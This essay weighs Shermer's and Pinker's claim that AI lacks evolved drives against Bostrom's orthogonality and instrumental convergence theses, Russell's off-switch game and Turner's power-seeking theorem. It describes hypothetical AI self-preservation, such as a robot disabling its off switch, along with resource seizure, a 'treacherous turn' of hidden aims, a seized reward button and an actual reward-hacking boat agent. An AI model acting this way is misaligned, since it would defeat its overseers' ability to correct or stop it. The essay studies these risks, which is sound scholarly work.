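# Michael Shermer's "no evolved drives" objection and the orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses

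## Shermer's argument that machines lack evolved drives

Michael Shermer, the American science writer who founded and publishes Skeptic magazine, argues that artificial intelligence will not turn on humanity because machines lack the motives that natural selection gave people. The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker holds a similar view. An evolved drive is a motive, such as the urge to dominate or to survive, that an organism has because it helped its ancestors reproduce, and computers have no such ancestors. Shermer thinks that people who forecast an AI catastrophe have unknowingly attributed human drives to machines, and that much of the danger disappears once they recognize the mistake.

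The catastrophe at issue is an existential risk, a threat of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) also counts a dystopia that never ends. The system that worries people most is a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human at nearly all mental tasks. Alignment is the work of making an AI's goals and behavior match what people want. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal only because it helps to reach something else. For most people, money is an instrumental goal, because they want it for what it buys.

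Shermer's standard example of the fear comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the subject to a wide audience. Bostrom imagines an AI whose only final goal is to make paperclips. After this paperclip maximizer uses up its raw materials, it takes whatever atoms are within reach, including those in human bodies, and goes on to turn first the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. It kills people because they are made of usable material, not because it bears them any ill will.

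### From four reasons to seven

Shermer had published the beginnings of the argument by January 2012. *In the Year 9595* (Shermer, 2012) asked whether Watson, the IBM computer that had beaten two champions of the quiz show Jeopardy! the year before, knew that it had won or felt any pride in winning.

In March 2017, Shermer gave four reasons for doubting that AI is a threat in a one-page *Scientific American* article, *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet*. First, he argued that an AI apocalypse requires a long series of contingencies, and the failure of any one would prevent it. Second, AI had developed more slowly than people predicted, which left time to build in checks. Third, he said that forecasters of doom draw a false analogy between natural and artificial intelligence, and here he first brings up evolved drives. Fourth, he argued that a computer would need emotions to "want"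 to turn the world into paperclips.

The same year, *Skeptic* ran a longer essay by Shermer, *Why Artificial Intelligence is Not an Existential Threat*, in a special section on AI danger in issue 22.2. Shermer distinguishes the fear of malevolent machines that enslave or exterminate people from the fear of an amoral AI that becomes too clever to stop and destroys people inadvertently. He rightly attributes the second fear to Bostrom and to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The distinction matters for judging what he says next, because an argument that machines will not crave power is a stronger objection to the malevolent robot than to the paperclip maximizer.

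His fullest statement is Skeptic's *When It Comes to AI, Think Protopia, Not Dystopia or Utopia*, which went online in July 2024. It opens with Yudkowsky's 2023 Time article, which predicted that a superhumanly smart AI built under anything like present conditions would most likely kill everyone on Earth. "Protopia" is the technology writer Kevin Kelly's word for a future that improves a little each year without ever becoming perfect. Shermer's example is the car, which since the 1950s has gained seat belts, air bags, anti-lock brakes and many other refinements. He now gives seven reasons, and the material on emotions and drives has moved to the front. His claim has also softened a little, from "not an existential threat" in 2017 to "very likely not" in the heading over the seven reasons.

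### Emotions and the urge to dominate

Shermer argues that emotions evolved as shortcuts for a slow brain. A human brain can hold only as many neurons as fit in a skull that must pass through the pelvis at birth, which limits its speed, and an animal that stopped to compute the odds of every danger would not live long. Anger makes people strike out in defence, fear makes them retreat, and disgust makes them expel what would harm them. Each emotion prompts, without calculation, the kind of act that on average helped Paleolithic people survive and reproduce. An AI, in Shermer's view, does not have the same limits, and its designers would have no reason to give it anger or fear. He makes an exception for terrorists who might do so on purpose, but he counts that as a problem of human nature.

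Shermer's argument is a persuasive account of why a machine need not feel rage, but it is weaker support for the claim that a machine would not act like a frightened animal. In his account, fear stands in for a computation that brains are too slow to finish. A system fast enough to finish it could work out, without fear, that something threatens its task and respond to the threat.

Shermer relies on Pinker's account of the urge to dominate. Pinker (2015) gave it in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, one of 186 responses to the online magazine Edge's annual question, *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* Shermer, Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Stuart Russell also responded. Pinker defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal and calls the goals themselves "extraneous to the intelligence". He attributes history's megalomaniacs and serial killers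 to testosterone-sensitive circuits that selection shaped in a particular primate lineage. In his view, people who expect a robot to depose its masters are projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence as such. He finds it telling that few of them imagine AI developing "along female lines", able to solve problems and with no wish to rule. Shermer quotes this in both 2017 and 2024. In the later essay, he draws the conclusion that gives his position its name, that without evolved drives "it will likely never occur to AIs to take such actions against us".

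Pinker's central point is sound. If goals are separate from intelligence, a more intelligent machine isn't necessarily more domineering. Bostrom starts from nearly the same premise, which he calls the orthogonality thesis, but reaches a much more worrying conclusion.

The argument rules out dominance as a final goal that arrives automatically with intelligence. Pinker knows that people also worry that an AI might pursue one programmed goal, such as commandeering energy, so cleverly that it tramples on others, such as human safety. He answers that engineers will build in safeguards with the common sense they bring to table saws and space heaters, and that slow progress will give them time. When he then asks whether an AI would disable the safeguards, he replies with another question (why would it want to?), which leads to the passage on alpha males. So even Pinker relies only partly on the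 absence of evolved drives.

### Wanting and feeling

Michael Chorost, a science writer, made the argument that bears most directly on the paperclip maximizer in Slate in the spring of 2016. Ariel Conn of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, reproduces much of it in a rebuttal, *When AI Journalism Goes Bad* (2016). In the passages Conn quotes, Chorost holds that an AI without feelings will be "unable to want to do anything at all", and that nothing acts independently without wanting. *Let artificial intelligence evolve?* (SelfAwarePatterns, 2016), a blog post largely sympathetic to him, quotes further passages. Chorost reasons that to be a threat, an AI would have to want to tile the Earth in solar panels, an image he takes from Bostrom. When people resisted, it would have to think of countermeasures and want to carry those out too. He wrote that present-day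 software cannot even want to keep existing, and that computer scientists have no idea how to change that.

Shermer adopts this and applies it to alignment. People who fear that an AI's values will diverge from human values assume that it can value something, but Shermer says valuing is a human characteristic that requires feeling.

The argument then depends on what "want" means. If it means felt desire, Chorost may well be right that software has none, but it is an open question whether a machine needs felt desire to pursue a goal persistently and effectively. Watson beat the champions without, by Shermer's account, even knowing that it was playing a game. If "want" means only that a system steers towards some result and corrects its course when something gets in the way, then wanting does not require feeling. Pinker leans towards this second meaning. In the Edge essay that Shermer quotes,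 he describes motivation as "a kind of feedback and control", a description that would fit a thermostat. Shermer cites Pinker and Chorost as allies without noting that they differ over what a motive is.

Chorost also argues that an AI that did come to want things would have to learn right from wrong to get by in a world that humans dominate. It would face rewards and punishments, including punishment by people for bad behaviour. By the time it could imagine covering the Earth in solar panels, he argues, it would know better than to do it. Shermer adds the philosopher Peter Singer's metaphor of an "escalator of reason". A creature may start reasoning for selfish ends, but reasoning tends towards universal application and can lead the reasoner to a real concern about harm to others. Chorost thinks AIs would have to step onto the escalator because they would need to bargain for goods in a human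 economy. Shermer asks why, if machines are to have moral emotions at all, those should not include reciprocity, cooperation and even altruism.

The best version of Shermer's case combines his two arguments into a dilemma. Either an AI has no feelings, and so wants nothing and threatens nobody, or it has feelings, and living among people will civilise it.

The civilising half is weaker because it works only as long as the AI needs human trade and has reason to fear human punishment, and the machine in dispute may have neither that need nor that fear. The blogger at SelfAwarePatterns fully accepts that an AI without wants would have no motive to take over the world, but disagrees with Chorost on this half. Chorost supposes that feelings would have to evolve. He pictures robots in a "lethally complex" environment that destroys the ineffective ones, while the successful ones pass their strategies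 to their offspring. He expects moral intuitions to follow, beginning with something as simple as "energy is good". The blogger replies that nobody can predict what would emerge from such an environment, and that it might have the morals of a shark, an animal that has done very well in evolution and eats its siblings in the womb.

That objection comes from someone on Shermer's side. It limits his whole argument, because machines lack evolved drives only as long as nobody subjects them to something like evolution.

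### Time, testing and the record

Shermer answers that an AI could acquire emotions on its own only if humans allowed it. He says they would not let this happen, and that they would see warning signs in time to intervene. Bostrom uses the phrase "treacherous turn" for the moment when an AI that has behaved well while weak becomes strong enough to stop pretending. The AI in Bostrom's scenario behaves well precisely so that nobody sees a warning sign, and Shermer does not explain what would produce one in that case.

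Shermer argues in all his texts that there is time to deal with AI's risks, but his reasons have changed. In his Scientific American column, he argued that AI had progressed slowly. He cited Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, who asked whether people would not notice a takeover and switch the computers off, and he mentioned the "big red button" that Google's DeepMind had devised for this purpose. He also borrowed a remark from Andrew Ng, then at the Chinese company Baidu, that such fears resemble worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Pinker had likewise put human-level AI 15 to 25 years off, "just as it always has been". By 2024, with ChatGPT in wide use, Shermer instead wrote that AI advances in increments, at a pace that has so far allowed for ethical deliberation. AI has advanced much faster than Shermer or Pinker expected in the 2010s, so the argument now has to depend on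 people being ready to notice trouble and act on it.

Shermer gives two further reasons. The first, taken from Pinker's 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, is that the doomsday story refutes itself. It requires humans gifted enough to build an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it, and an AI brilliant enough to rewire brains that still causes havoc through elementary misunderstandings. The second is that technology has historically led to neither utopias nor dystopias. In 2017 he put the success rate of apocalyptic predictions at zero percent, but that figure is weak evidence against predictions of human extinction, because nobody would be alive to count one that came true.

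The chain of contingencies comes from *Artificial intelligence will not turn into a Frankenstein's monster*, a Guardian article by Alan Winfield, a professor of engineering in Bristol (Winfield, 2014). Winfield argues that disaster follows only if people build an AI equal to a human, the AI comes to understand fully how it works, it improves itself into a superintelligence, it starts "accidentally or maliciously" to consume resources, and people fail to pull the plug. He judges the risk improbable, though not impossible. The whole chain is less likely than any single step, but how much less depends on the steps. If each of the five has a 50 percent chance given the earlier ones, the chain has about a 3 percent chance. If each has a 90 percent chance, the chain has a 59 percent chance. Winfield's conclusion therefore needs a reason to think the individual steps are unlikely. Shermer offers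 one for the step where the AI begins to consume resources, which is that machines lack evolved drives.

### What Shermer grants

In his 2024 Skeptic essay, Shermer describes AI as "not risk-free" and asks for "measured caution" in place of apocalyptic rhetoric. He rejects the precautionary principle, under which sceptics would have to prove AI safe. He argues that nobody can prove a negative, that the principle alarms the public, and that a pause would delay new drugs and treatments. But he recommends the overview by Hendrycks and colleagues, who work at the Center for AI Safety, and quotes their four headings at length: malicious use, a race between companies and nations, accidents inside organisations, and "rogue AIs" that escape control.

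The paper is a surprising one for Shermer to endorse. The passage he quotes on rogue AIs says that it might in some cases be "instrumentally rational" for AIs to seek power. That is a claim about means and ends, and it doesn't assume that AIs have an alpha male's drive to dominate. Shermer's quotation also omits some sentences from the paper's summary. In one, Hendrycks and colleagues warn that natural selection among AIs may lead to selfish traits, as competing developers and users keep some systems and discard others. In another, they warn that AIs could pursue flawed objectives to an extreme degree, which is the general form of the paperclip problem. Their small-scale example is a program that OpenAI researchers trained in 2016 to play a boat-racing game. The program learned to circle three targets indefinitely because this scored more points than finishing the race, even though it kept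 crashing into other boats and setting its own on fire.

In his survey of what he calls AI dystopians, Shermer gives a fairly full summary of the argument that his own seven reasons for doubt most need to answer. It comes from *Our Final Invention* (2013), by the documentary filmmaker James Barrat. Barrat argues that a superintelligence will seek energy and resources so that it can carry on with whatever its makers programmed it to do. It will also foresee attempts to switch it off and resist them, since it cannot complete its task while it is off. None of Shermer's seven reasons addresses Barrat's argument by name. A commenter called John had noticed a similar gap in 2017. Beneath *Apocalypse A.I.* (2017), the copy of Shermer's Scientific American column on his own site, John wrote that he did not buy Bostrom's argument either, but that Shermer had avoided it.

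Chorost's claim that wanting requires feeling comes closest to an answer. If he is right, Barrat's machine would never start pursuing a goal. Yet Chorost also writes that an AI that wanted anything would have to learn morals "in order to survive", and that it would bargain for goods. In his article, the robots care about survival because they evolve under lethal conditions. Shermer quotes the conclusion but leaves out the robots, so in his version any AI that wants something already cares about staying alive and acquiring things. The instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same instrumental goals, predicts this, and its defenders do not appeal to evolution to argue for it.

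## The orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses

Like Shermer, Nick Bostrom begins by warning against reading human motives into machines. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) points out that even an alien would probably care about food, injury and offspring, because it too would have evolved. An artificial mind need not care about any of these. Its only final goal could be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to calculate the digits of pi forever. Bostrom then argues for two theses, one about the goals an intelligent machine could have and one about what it would do to reach them.

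### Intelligence and final goals

According to the orthogonality thesis, more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which is close to Pinker's definition. He allows for some exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that strongly wanted to be stupid and could rewrite itself would not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is only about what is possible, so it does not imply that engineers could easily give a superintelligence the goal they want.

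The obvious objection is that a sufficiently intelligent machine would discover what is morally right and act on it, which is roughly the hope behind Singer's "escalator of reason". In reply, Bostrom draws on David Hume, who held that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. If Hume was right, a machine could learn every moral truth without being motivated to act on any of them. Bostrom's thesis could still hold if Hume was wrong and some beliefs do motivate on their own, because a strong enough standing desire could override those beliefs, or a machine could become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring them.

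Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pain unless it falls on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on a Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, because the man could still be a superb planner. A machine could likewise combine odd values with great competence.

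Armstrong defends a narrower version of the thesis in *General Purpose Intelligence*. He argues that superintelligent agents with essentially any goal can exist, both as theoretical designs too impractical to build and as physically possible machines.

The orthogonality thesis depends heavily on how intelligence is defined. If intelligence means skill at planning, it is hard to see what would stop an intelligent machine from having a strange goal. The thesis is then fairly safe but modest, because it removes the reassurance that a clever machine must also be good without showing that anyone is likely to build one with a terrible goal.

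### Goals that serve almost any other goal

The instrumental convergence thesis is more ambitious. Bostrom argues that some things would improve an agent's chances of success for a wide range of final goals and in a wide range of situations, and that many intelligent agents will therefore probably pursue them. He lists five:

- Self-preservation, because an agent that still exists in the future can go on working towards its goal.
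- Goal-content integrity, meaning the protection of its present final goals, because an agent that acquires different ones will stop working for those it has now.
- Cognitive enhancement, because better reasoning and better information lead to better decisions.
- Technological perfection, because better tools get more of what the agent wants out of the same materials.
- Resource acquisition, because matter, energy and computing power help with almost any project, including backups and defences.

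Each of these instrumental goals has exceptions. Software that can copy itself may have little reason to protect any one copy. An agent might change its own goals so that others can trust it to keep a bargain. An agent with access to reliable experts may have little use for more intelligence. Bostrom gives the example of the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and digests part of its brain. Gathering resources may not be worth the effort for an agent that lacks the technology to do it efficiently, or that faces rivals as strong as itself.

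Even a modest goal can be unsafe. Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check the count repeatedly. Each check adds less certainty than the last, but the AI has a reason to continue as long as it has no better use for the resources.

Like Chorost, Bostrom accepts that an AI might treat people well because cooperation serves its goal. But he writes that if an AI calculating digits of pi came to expect more digits from destroying humanity than from cooperating with it, the AI's behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn".

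### Drives that are not instincts

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had made the convergence argument four years earlier in *The basic AI drives* (2008). He disputes the assumption that an AI with harmless goals will be harmless. He expects advanced systems to have several "drives" unless their designers take care, including drives to protect themselves and to acquire resources and use them efficiently.

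The word "drive" invites confusion with the evolved drives that Shermer has in mind. Omohundro means "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted", a definition that Bostrom quotes, and these tendencies result from planning. Bostrom avoids the word because it suggests an inner urge that willpower might resist. In his example, most people file a tax return because failing to do so would cause trouble for nearly everything else they want, yet nobody would say that they have a drive to file it. Machines could therefore have drives in Omohundro's sense even if Shermer is right that they lack evolved ones.

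In a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) mocked old science-fiction covers that showed a bug-eyed monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress, because they implied that a giant insect would share the desires of human men. He wrote that an AI need not hate or love people, but "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else".

He and Nate Soares returned to the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Instrumental Convergence*, a page of the book's online supplement, compares AIs to drivers who have different destinations but almost all need to stop for fuel. They write that the problem is "not malice, but indifference". Like Barrat, they expect a superintelligence to want to survive so that it can achieve its goals, even if it has no survival instinct.

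Yudkowsky and Soares accept that an AI could care deeply about people, but they think current methods are unlikely to produce one that does, because researchers can neither predict nor shape the goals that come out of training. This empirical claim about training is not part of either of Bostrom's theses, but Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction of disaster depends on it at least as much as on instrumental convergence.

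### Fetching the coffee

Stuart Russell, who debated Pinker on the subject in 2020, gives the shortest version of the survival argument in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*: a machine can't fetch the coffee if it's dead.

The argument assumes little, as a numerical example shows. Suppose a robot's only objective is to deliver coffee, and there is a 10 percent chance that somebody will switch it off on the way. If it leaves the switch alone, it succeeds with probability 0.90. Disabling the switch first removes that risk, but the extra work adds a 1 percent chance of failure, so the robot succeeds with probability 0.99. A robot that maximizes its chance of success therefore disables the switch, even though the calculation has no term for survival and nothing that corresponds to fear.

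It does rest on other assumptions. The robot has to know about the switch and be able to reach it. Its objective also must not penalize tampering. A penalty of more than 0.09 for disabling the switch would reverse the choice, as would an added disadvantage of more than ten percentage points. Finally, the objective has to be unconditional, an assumption the philosopher Maarten Boudry disputes.

### The off-switch game

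In *The Off-Switch Game*, Russell and three colleagues in Berkeley (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) examine the claim that an AI has no reason to resist being switched off unless somebody programs it to preserve itself. They reject it for an ordinary robot that takes its objective for granted. They then study how the robot's choice would change if it tried to do what a human wants but wasn't sure what that is.

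The robot moves first and has three options. It can act at once, switch itself off, or tell the human what it plans and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. Suppose the robot thinks that its plan has a 60 percent chance of being worth +1 to the human and a 40 percent chance of being worth −2. The options then compare as follows:

| Robot's choice | Calculation | Expected value |
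|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−2) | −0.2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Let an informed human decide | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 | 0.6 |

Waiting is best because the human stops the plan exactly when it would do harm. The robot therefore treats an attempt to switch it off as evidence that the plan was bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the plan would turn out well or badly.

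The result weakens when the human makes mistakes. If the human in the example chooses wrongly one time in ten, waiting is still worth 0.46, more than the alternatives. But if the robot is 99 percent sure that its plan is worth +1, acting at once is worth 0.97 and waiting for the same human is worth only about 0.89, so the robot goes ahead without asking. Sometimes people would want that. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give its passenger an off switch. The danger is that a robot that is just as confident but wrong would also go ahead without asking.

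Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot that is more uncertain than its evidence warrants does its job worse. The model also assumes that the robot can learn what the human wants only by watching how the human uses the switch. If it had another source, it might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

Pinker could take some encouragement from this work, which sketches the kind of safeguard he expects engineers to build in. It also shows that leaving out a survival instinct is not enough, because the coffee robot has no such instinct and still disables its off switch.

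### Turner's theorem

The coffee robot has one particular goal. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019, final version 2021), Turner, Smith and colleagues tried to work out mathematically how many other goals would lead to the same behaviour. They cite Pinker's debate with Russell as one source of the suspicion that such worries merely project human traits onto machines.

Suppose, for example, that an agent will spend the rest of time in one of four end states. One is shutdown, and the agent can reach the other three only by staying on. Its goal assigns a reward to each state. If the four rewards are independent random draws from the same range, each state is equally likely to have the highest, so staying on is best for three goals in four. If the agent could reach 99 end states by staying on, instead of three, staying on would be best for 99 goals in 100.

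The theorem applies to any assignment of rewards, whether or not they are drawn independently, and covers every way of shuffling them among the states. Suppose shutdown is worth 5 and the other three states are worth 3, 2 and 1, so that the agent prefers to be shut down. Of the 24 ways to distribute those four numbers, 6 leave the 5 on shutdown and the other 18 favour staying on. This is what Turner and colleagues mean by "most" goals. They prove similar results for much larger environments, provided that the options on one side include a copy of the options on the other. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions favour avoiding the ghosts, even though few of them resemble the game's real score.

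They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals and measure it with a formula:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here s is the agent's current state, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight it gives to the future. V* is the most reward it could collect from that state onwards. R(s) is the reward for the current state, which is excluded because the agent cannot change it. E is the average over possible goals, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, a shut-down agent has a power of 1/2. An agent that cares about the long run and can choose among three end states has a power of 3/4, which is the average value of the highest of three draws.

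The theorem covers agents that act optimally in a finite, fully observable world, and Turner and colleagues say that trained systems are rarely optimal. They conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others.

### Random goals and trained goals

Developers do not pick an AI's goals at random, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge. The philosopher David Thorstad builds an objection on this point in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). He imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. If the two values were swapped, he would rob her. If blackmail and murder were added to his options, most ways of shuffling his values would favour some crime. But he is no more likely to commit one, because his upbringing did not work by shuffling his values. He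 thinks the same holds for a machine that learns its values from reasonably good training.

Thorstad also objects to counting states. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that most goals favour going to Dreamland. Either designers have an easy way to make AIs safe, or a sophisticated agent would see that the Dreamland states are much alike and value them similarly. Thorstad is sympathetic to the second answer, which would mean that the number of states is not a good guide to what an agent would do.

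Another philosopher, Christian Tarsney, offers a partial defence in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). He uses random goals to represent ignorance of what an agent wants, and does not claim that training produces anything like them. He grants that future AIs may have values that make them disinclined to seek power, but thinks a 50 percent chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek it is more than enough to justify worry.

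Thorstad's objection is a strong argument against reading Turner's theorem as a forecast, but it doesn't weaken the coffee robot example, because that robot's goal is not random. Its designers wanted it to fetch coffee, but they left the other things they care about out of its goal.

Thorstad responds to such cases by arguing that modern systems fill in what the instruction leaves out. Using a scenario that Russell had offered as a warning, he asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024, to suppose that it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would give tumours to every living person to speed up its research. GPT-4o answered that it would not, because its purpose would be to save lives. The reply is good evidence that the model understood what people want, but weaker evidence of how a system would act with a real task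 and real obstacles, since a model can describe good conduct without following it.

### Some power and all of it

Another objection is that a thing can be useful without being worth pursuing. Gallow observes in *Instrumental Divergence* that being a billionaire would help him with many of his aims, but he is unlikely to try to become one because it would take too much time and he would probably fail. An AI whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to hoard resources or invent new technology first, because doing so would only delay the delivery.

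Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that a superintelligence's desires are random and asks what decision theory then predicts. He finds tendencies towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards choices that leave more choices later. He finds no general tendency towards survival, self-improvement, new technology or resources. Even the tendency to keep present desires is disputed. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a paper in *Philosophical Studies*, argues that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals, because dropping a goal is not a failure to pursue any goal the agent still has.

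Tarsney finds more support for the claim that agents will tend to seek survival. He measures an agent's power by the range of outcomes, and of probabilities for those outcomes, that it can bring about. A surviving agent can usually bring about whatever would have happened without it by doing nothing, and it has other options too. Survival therefore doesn't usually narrow the range, and an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose it.

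The two results are compatible, because Tarsney's comparison leaves out the downsides of ensuring survival, while Gallow counts them. The coffee robot gives up one percentage point to disable its switch but would not give up eleven. People who expect a superintelligence to seek resources often reply that nothing would have much of a downside for it. Gallow answers that a downside is simply something an agent does not want, so this reply assumes knowledge of what the agent wants. That is a fair warning, but a more capable agent would probably need less time and fail less often, and delay and failure are downsides under most goals.

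Tarsney also shows that some kinds of power cannot be ranked without knowing the agent's goal. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One position lets an agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. A second position lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to one half and leaves each of the others at one sixth. An agent that dreads one outcome and is happy with the other three should take the first position, because it guarantees a good result and the second gives only a five-in-six chance of one. An agent that wants one particular outcome should take the second, because it gives that outcome a chance of one half instead of one third.

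Thorstad asks how much power an agent would want. He distinguishes three claims: that power would help many agents, that they would pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The argument for catastrophe depends on an AI that gives such things far too little weight. The coffee example does not show that an AI would be like this, and the AI in it only disables a switch, which is far short of taking control of the world.

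Tarsney replies that the amount of power within reach matters. Near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty, would tempt most agents that maximise expected value, unless they already expect to do very well without it or would have to give up a great deal to get it. He thinks instrumental convergence may predict rather little in a world of many strong rivals, where seeking power is risky.

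He adds that one agent can gain power without another losing it. If several friends order a pizza together and each would happily accept whatever any of the others suggested, each has complete power over the toppings. Agents compete for power when they want different things and will not give way.

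## How AI-risk writers answered Shermer and Pinker

In March 2016, Yudkowsky combined the orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses with two further claims and asked the economist Bryan Caplan, who doubted that AI was a serious danger, which of the four he denied. Caplan answered on the blog EconLog. Yudkowsky's statements, in shortened form, were:

- Orthogonality: intelligence can serve any compact goal, so AIs are not automatically nice.
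- Instrumental convergence: an AI need not hate people to hurt them. A paperclip maximizer would want to gain resources, improve itself and hide its real aims until it was nearly certain to win.
- Rapid gains: AIs may well become far more capable than people, perhaps very quickly.
- Conclusion: together, these make unfriendly AI a critical problem to solve.

Caplan agreed that AIs are not automatically nice, and he accepted instrumental convergence in a single word. He rejected rapid gains, saying he would be grateful for self-driving cars before his younger son could drive in ten years. Driverless taxis were carrying passengers well within that time. He also rejected the conclusion, because no creature or group is automatically nice and the argument therefore needs the stronger premise that AIs have a real chance of being dangerously un-nice. He found that plausible only because governments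 would build such AIs on purpose. A reader objected that instrumental convergence, which Caplan had accepted, seems to imply that people could easily build one by accident.

Shermer and Pinker never filled in Yudkowsky's list, but their published arguments show roughly where each would get off:

| Statement | Pinker | Shermer |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonality | Accepts it as a point from Hume | Relies on it against the fear of domineering machines, but expects a capable AI to learn morality |
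| Instrumental convergence | Denies that an intelligent system must protect itself | Gives no direct answer, but denies that an AI without feelings would want anything |
| Rapid gains | Doubts that "superintelligence" is a clear idea | Expects gradual progress, with time to intervene |
| Conclusion | Trusts ordinary engineering to prevent disaster | Thinks AI is very likely not an existential threat |

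### Would a capable AI learn morality?

Pinker accepted orthogonality most plainly in his debate with Russell on the Future of Life Institute podcast *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020). He said that what an agent wants and how it gets it are separate questions, and he called the thesis a "fancy-schmancy" name for Hume's distinction between goals and intelligence.

Shermer's objection also relies on the premise that intelligence does not bring goals with it. If so, an intelligent machine would not automatically want to dominate anyone or to be kind. This is in tension with his other argument, that a capable AI would learn right from wrong.

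The two claims are compatible if morality comes from the AI's circumstances and not from its intelligence. Chorost argues this way in *The Philosophical Argument Against Artificial Intelligence Killing Us All* (2016), the Slate article that Shermer quotes. He says that an AI will need a moral sense to survive "in a world dominated by humans". Pinker attached a similar condition in the debate. He said that once our interests depend on how others treat us, we can no longer claim that only our own interests count, and something like the Golden Rule follows.

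On this reading, decent behaviour is an instrumental goal, useful to almost any agent that has to bargain with people who can punish it. Chorost's argument is then a case of instrumental convergence, so it holds only while the AI needs the bargain. Matthew Graves, a staff writer at Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described this limit in *Why We Should Be Concerned About Artificial Superintelligence*, a reply that Skeptic printed in the same 2017 issue as Shermer's essay. He expects agents with ambitious goals to conflict over resources unless they care about each other's welfare or are so evenly matched that they gain more from trade than from force.

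Graves also doubts that rewards and punishments would civilise an AI. Suppose a machine learns from a reward button that its trainer presses. It gets the most reward by pleasing the trainer while it is weak, but it can get more by seizing the button once it is strong enough.

Chorost's one good reply is that an AI that grew up among people might come to value their welfare for its own sake. Bostrom's point about goal-content integrity would then support Chorost, because such an AI would protect that value as it became more powerful. But bargaining rewards decent behaviour whatever the reason behind it, so an AI that behaved decently only because it was useful would do just as well. Shermer therefore needs another reason to expect real concern for people. The "escalator of reason" provides one only if reasoning can change what an agent ultimately wants, which is very close to what the orthogonality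 thesis rules out.

### Lust for power, feelings and open-ended goals

Graves largely agrees with Shermer about evolved drives. He writes that AI systems will probably lack human motives such as aggression or a lust for power, but he expects them to lack empathy, fairness and respect too. This is an effective reply to the argument from evolution, because natural selection also gave people the feelings that restrain them.

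Graves argues that the danger comes from open-ended goals. He imagines a machine whose task is to put a single strawberry on a plate and then stop. Like Bostrom's AI with its 32 paperclips, the machine can always make success a little more certain, for example by seizing the world's computers to simulate all the ways it could be wrong about the strawberry. Graves attributes this to the standard mathematics of decision-making, in which an agent picks the action with the highest expected value.

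The obvious fixes have their own problems. Designers could penalize plans that have a large impact on the world, but they would first have to define "impact". They could have the machine accept a plan that is good enough, but building a second machine that always seeks the best plan might meet that standard. Graves considered the problem largely unsolved in 2017. His argument applies most directly to machines that calculate and maximize in this way, and less clearly to those that have learned to do a job the way people do it.

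Émile Torres, who writes about existential risk, more bluntly called Shermer's argument "a jumble of misconstrued ideas" in *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously* (2017), an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Shermer had accused the forecasters of reading human nature into machines. Torres answered that writers on AI safety constantly warn against doing so, and that many of them worry, as Bostrom certainly does, precisely because an artificial mind could be so unlike a human one.

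Torres compares humanity to an ant colony on a building site. The builders do not hate the ants, but they want to build houses and have bulldozers, so they kill them. The comparison shows that harm does not require malice, but is less convincing as a forecast of extinction. One reader of Caplan's post quoted the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, who observed that people leave most ants alone and that the world's ants still weigh about as much as its people. Another reader replied that ants do useful ecological work, whereas a superintelligence might have no use for people and might regard them as the only threat to it.

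Torres called Shermer's use of Chorost perhaps "the most egregious error" in the essay. Torres noted that a word processor corrects spelling without emotions, and that a bulldozer with a shoe wedged against its throttle can wreck a city without them. Torres also borrowed an example from Olle Häggström, another writer on existential risk, who asked whether a heat-seeking missile needs emotions to strike its target.

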